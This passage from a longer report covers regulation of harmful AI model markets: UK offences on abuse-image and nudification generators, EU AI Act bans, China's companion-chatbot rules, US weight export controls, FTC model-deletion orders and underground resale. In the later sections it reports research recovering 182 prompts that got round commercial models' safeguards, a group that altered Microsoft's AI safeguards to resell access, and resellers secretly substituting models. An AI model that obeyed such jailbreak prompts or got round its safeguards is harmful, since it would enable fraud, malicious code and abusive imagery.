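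It was already illegal to make, possess or distribute the images themselves, whether or not AI produced them, but there was a gap in the law on the models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders fine-tune ready-made models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results to other offenders at a large profit. This is a secondary market in the strict sense. The factsheet gives no sales figures, but it describes a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that looks for such material, found the page.

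Parliament has passed the offence, but ministers have to bring it into force. On August 25, 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence and its versions for Scotland and Northern Ireland as not in force. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), published in October, describes it as existing law, so ministers may have brought it into force since August.

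The main objection is that the offence could catch ordinary developers, because offenders can misuse many general image models. The government replies that it is targeting people who optimise a model for abuse, and the words "made or adapted for use" support that reading. A person accused of possessing or supplying a model also has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. This defence matters in a market where the record of a model's origins gets lost. Someone who merges a dozen models from strangers could unknowingly produce a model derived from an illegal one, and would have to convince a court that nothing about the files looked suspicious.

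A website that stores a user's upload has its own defence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This is fair to a host with millions of files, but it gives the host little reason to look for illegal ones.

Researchers cannot easily check whether a suspect model produces abuse images without possessing it. The Act lets a minister authorise organisations to hold such models for testing, but anyone without authorisation takes a legal risk by examining one.

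A second offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. It has been in force since June 29, 2026, and the maximum sentence is three years. It applies to making, adapting, supplying and offering such a tool, but not to possessing one. This difference from the first offence makes sense, because only adults can consent to intimate images of themselves.

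The test for nudification tools is whether a reasonable person would consider that the maker or supplier intended the tool for that use, so a harmless name on the download page does not protect the seller. Sellers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on anyone who had not consented. This would probably be much harder for someone who sells the file than for someone who rents out the tool and can block requests. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

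### The EU ban covers supply and some use

From December 2, 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent; it also bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, subject to any defence in national law for people who have a right to do so (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

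The ban applies to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Building one or keeping one on a computer does not by itself breach the ban.

| Conduct | UK: child abuse image generators | UK: nudification tools | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possessing | Yes | No | No |
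| Supplying | Yes | Yes | Yes, when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service |
| Offering to supply | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned separately |
| Using | Other offences cover the images | Other offences cover the images | Yes, if the deployer uses it for this purpose |

The EU ban is broader than the British offences in one respect. It applies to a provider whose system is meant to produce the banned material, and also to one whose system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it because the provider did not take reasonable safety measures. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that this second test covers results users can get without significant technical changes, and that a provider's safeguards must include correcting reported misuse. A company could therefore break the ban with a general image model it never intended for this purpose.

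The ban covers companies that run apps more clearly than people who trade files. It applies to AI systems, and according to the AI Act's recitals, a model is not a system until someone adds further components, such as an interface. The seller of an adapter on its own could therefore argue that the ban does not apply, whereas the British definition clearly includes the adapter. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately, so the ban on use probably does not cover someone who runs a model at home. "Placing on the market" covers only the first commercial supply in the EU, so someone who gives a copy to a friend or resells one unchanged could argue that the term does not apply to them.

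The penalties differ too. The AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small firms. A seller with Lena's turnover of €120,000 would risk at most €8,400, while a British seller of models designed to produce child sexual abuse content would risk prison. Separate EU legislation may narrow this gap. AFP's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports a June 2026 deal on rules under which designers of such systems could go to jail.

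EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but argues that lawmakers rushed the ban through in the wrong procedure. It also points out that companies can still export systems that the AI Act prohibits inside the EU. The British offences go further because they also apply to UK nationals and companies that act abroad.

In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland objected that adding new bans would push the adoption of the Omnibus closer to the start of August 2026, although companies needed to know the requirements well before then. Ireland supported including the bans. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, giving companies the short notice that Finland had wanted to avoid. The short negotiations may also have contributed to the gaps for adapters and resale.

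It will be difficult to tell whether either ban works. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. But one model can produce thousands of images, so the number of images could keep growing even if fewer people sold models.

### China acts through the companies that host agents

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator covered services for the public that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It targeted companion chatbots more than agents that sort email.

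Under the draft, a provider had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and watch for emotional dependence. If a user threatened suicide, a person had to take over the conversation. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needed a safety assessment. Authorities could suspend a service that refused to correct its faults, but the draft did not ban making or owning an agent.

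As the rules approached, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that the two companies would nevertheless switch off agents their users had created. A likely reason is that checking them would take too long. If a company hosted a million such agents and spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 83 years of full-time work, whereas the company could switch them all off with a single decision.

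The main objection to the approach is that a harmless language tutor disappears along with a character that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, and the tutor's maker may have no way to appeal. Users can also lose a companion they care about. One reply is that the host cannot tell which agents are harmless without checking them, and could bring some back after a review. The draft also required companies to give notice before they withdrew a function, which would soften the loss for users but not help makers who had spent months on an agent.

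Rules for hosts take effect quickly because the agents run on the host's machines, but they do little about agents that run elsewhere. A user who kept the text describing a persona could give it to an open-weight model on a private computer, much as Eliason's buyers connect Felix's files to a model of their choice.

### The American export control that never applied

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first US control on model weights. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. The control did not cover use of the model over the internet.

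Published weights were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because a licence would achieve little if the buyer could download a better model for free.

The control would hardly have affected the markets described so far. Its threshold was about 33 times the compute used to train Lena's base model. Eliason never held Claude's weights, and nearly everything on Civitai and Hugging Face is published. The control would have mattered if a large developer had sold a complete copy of its best model to a foreign company.

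The exemption left the most complete way to spread a model the least regulated, which critics could call an odd result. A developer would have needed a licence to sell its weights to one company in Poland, which was not among the 18 countries, but could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including that company's rivals in China. Defenders could reply that export law generally does not restrict published information, and that open models benefit research and competition in ways that a private sale does not. Few developers would also give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application.

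The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries in its second tier. The department told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

The control on weights therefore never had any effect, and there is no evidence about how well it would have worked. The department does not appear to have introduced another control specifically on weights. Older rules still restrict exports of advanced chips, dealings with sanctioned buyers and support for foreign weapons programmes. A seller of ordinary agents needs no special licence for the weights if they avoid those buyers and uses.

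### Orders to delete a model

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Since 2019 it has sometimes required a company to delete unlawfully obtained data and any model built on it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because it makes the company give up what it gained.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company used millions of faces from its users' photographs to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the data it had derived from users' faces, and any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

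The second case concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's personal information without proper parental consent. In March 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the information and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

A deletion order can be disproportionate to the breach. If 1,000 of the ten million pictures used to train a model were unlawful, an order with Everalbum's wording would still require the company to delete the whole model. The argument for such an order is that the company could otherwise keep the benefit of the unlawful data, since nobody can reliably remove the influence of particular examples from a large model. The company can also retrain on lawful data. Retraining is a reasonable demand of someone like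 Lena, whose fine-tune cost about €140, but a very heavy one for the developer of a large base model.

Deletion may also come too late to have much effect on the company. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision by the time of the settlement, said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photographs. The orders against Everalbum and WW both came from settlements, so neither case tested whether a court would impose deletion on a company that contested it.

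### What a deletion order could achieve after 500 sales

A hypothetical seller, Northgate, fine-tunes a model on children's health records that it had no right to use. It sells 500 copies at $400 each before the FTC discovers the breach. An order like the one against Everalbum would make Northgate delete the data and its own copy of the model, and stop it from selling more copies. The order would not directly bind the 500 buyers, who were not parties to the case and may have known nothing about the records.

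The FTC could also require Northgate to write to every buyer, telling them to delete their copies. The agency's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in shops, required the company to tell third parties to delete images and any algorithms they had built from them. If 80% of Northgate's buyers read the letter and half of those deleted their copies, 200 copies would disappear and 300 would remain.

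If 200 of a model's 500 buyers delete their copies, how much that helps depends on the harm. If the model gives bad health advice and all buyers use it equally, the deletions prevent 40% of the future harm. If the model can recite a child's diagnosis, one remaining copy is enough to expose the child. Even if each buyer independently had a 99% chance of deleting, the chance that all 500 would do so is less than 1%.

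The letter would also give a gym or clinic in the EU that had checked the model in good faith clear evidence that it was trained unlawfully. The business would then find it much harder to justify continued use under data protection law. Large, visible companies would therefore have more reason to comply than individuals who run the model at home.

Northgate would still have its $200,000. The US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC cannot recover money for consumers through the court procedure it had mostly relied on. The FTC has other routes, including the penalties for breaches of children's privacy law that WW paid, but they do not cover every case. The prospect of deleting the master file will not much deter a seller who expects to sell most of its copies before anyone investigates.

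Requiring Northgate to refund $400 to each buyer who signed a statement of deletion would reduce its proceeds and lead more buyers to answer the letter. If every buyer took part, Northgate would have to return all the money it had taken. Some buyers would claim the refund and keep the file, as with the warranties discussed earlier, but signing a false statement exposes a business to a risk that ignoring a letter does not.

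A recall works best if the seller prepares for it. Northgate could have kept a list of buyers and written into each contract that the right to use the model ends on notice of a legal defect. If it had rented out the model from its own servers, an order could have ended all 500 customers' access in a day.

### Whether bans drive the trade underground

A common objection to all these measures is that the trade will continue in secret, without any checks. Criminals already run such a market, and researchers have studied it since shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

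In *Malla*, named after their term for such services, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) examined 212 services that used language models for purposes such as writing malicious code and fraudulent emails. One charged 78 cents for 50 messages, and another charged $64.98 a month. The best-known, WormGPT, took in about $28,000 in two months, roughly a seventh of what Eliason's revenue dashboard showed for his business over a similar period.

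Only 14 of the 212 services came from underground marketplaces and forums, and the other 198 were on two public sites where anyone could publish a chatbot. The researchers traced the services to eight underlying models and recovered 182 prompts that got around the safeguards of commercial ones. Many sellers were therefore reselling access to a reputable company's model with an added prompt. The company could close their accounts or block the prompts, and the public sites could remove the chatbots. Services built on open-weight models without safeguards did not depend on such accounts or prompts.

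The counts date from 2023, but later reports describe a similar trade. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services that used the WormGPT name and found that they ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. The original WormGPT service had shut down, and unrelated sellers were using its name.

Unit 42 described another successor, WormGPT 4, in November 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access, and the $220 package included the source code. Monthly subscribers depend on the seller, but someone who buys the code can keep using it and resell it even if the seller disappears or gets arrested. The $220 package therefore makes the illegal trade more like Eliason's.

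These findings show that illegal trade can survive, but not that bans create it. No study compares harm before and after a ban on a type of model. The prices are also weak evidence, because subscriptions advertised for less than some from 2023 could mean either that restrictions have failed to make the services scarce or that the products are poor and few people want them.

The objection can at least be made more precise. If a fraction m of users move underground after a ban, and each then does k times as much harm as before, the ban reduces harm as long as

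m × k < 1.

If only 5% of a nudification site's casual users would look for a replacement if it were removed, each of them would have to do 20 times as much harm as before to cancel the benefit. People who seek out child abuse models are probably much more determined. If 80% of them moved elsewhere, an increase of more than a quarter in the harm each one did would raise the total harm.

That calculation doesn't account for police enforcement. Under the British offence, officers who find an abuse model on a computer can bring a charge even if the owner has deleted every image. Sellers also have to advertise somewhere, which exposes them to investigators. The trade in abuse models was already partly hidden before the ban, so the risk of driving it further underground is a weaker objection than it is for image models in general, some of whose makers already share their work only in private groups.

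### Resellers who deliver a different model

Restrictions on useful products create a different black market. Some people cannot buy access to a leading model because its developer does not serve their country or accept their method of payment, and others find it too expensive. "Shadow APIs" offer them the same model through a middleman. (An API is a connection that lets one program send requests to another.)

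*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and compared three of them with the official versions. Results differed by up to 47% on some tasks, and answers to unsafe requests varied unpredictably. About 46% of tests to identify a model by its answers failed to confirm that it was the one advertised. Three services are too few to estimate how common fraud is across the market, but the papers that relied on them may have reported results for the wrong model.

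*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Answers from 11 of the 31 services differed measurably from those of the published weights. The hosts may have quantised the weights to save money or made a software mistake. Either way, customers who paid for the full model got something else, but only a host that knew about the difference would have deceived them.

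Deliberate substitution is profitable because customers see only the answers. A reseller that charges $6 per million tokens for an official model that costs it $10 would lose $4 on every million by delivering what it advertised. If it sends 60% of requests to an inferior model that costs $1, its average cost falls to $4.60 and it earns $1.40 per million. A customer who asks a few test questions will see some excellent answers and may blame the bad ones on chance.

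Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on a model's answers are unreliable when a provider mixes models in this way or substitutes a quantised copy. They suggest running models in secure hardware that can prove which weights it has loaded. Resellers that depend on cheating will not volunteer for this, but honest ones could use it to justify a higher price.

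A middleman may be selling stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to enter its AI service. According to the company, the group altered the service's safeguards and resold access to people who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the company cancelled the stolen credentials. Microsoft could cut off this access because the model still ran on its own machines.
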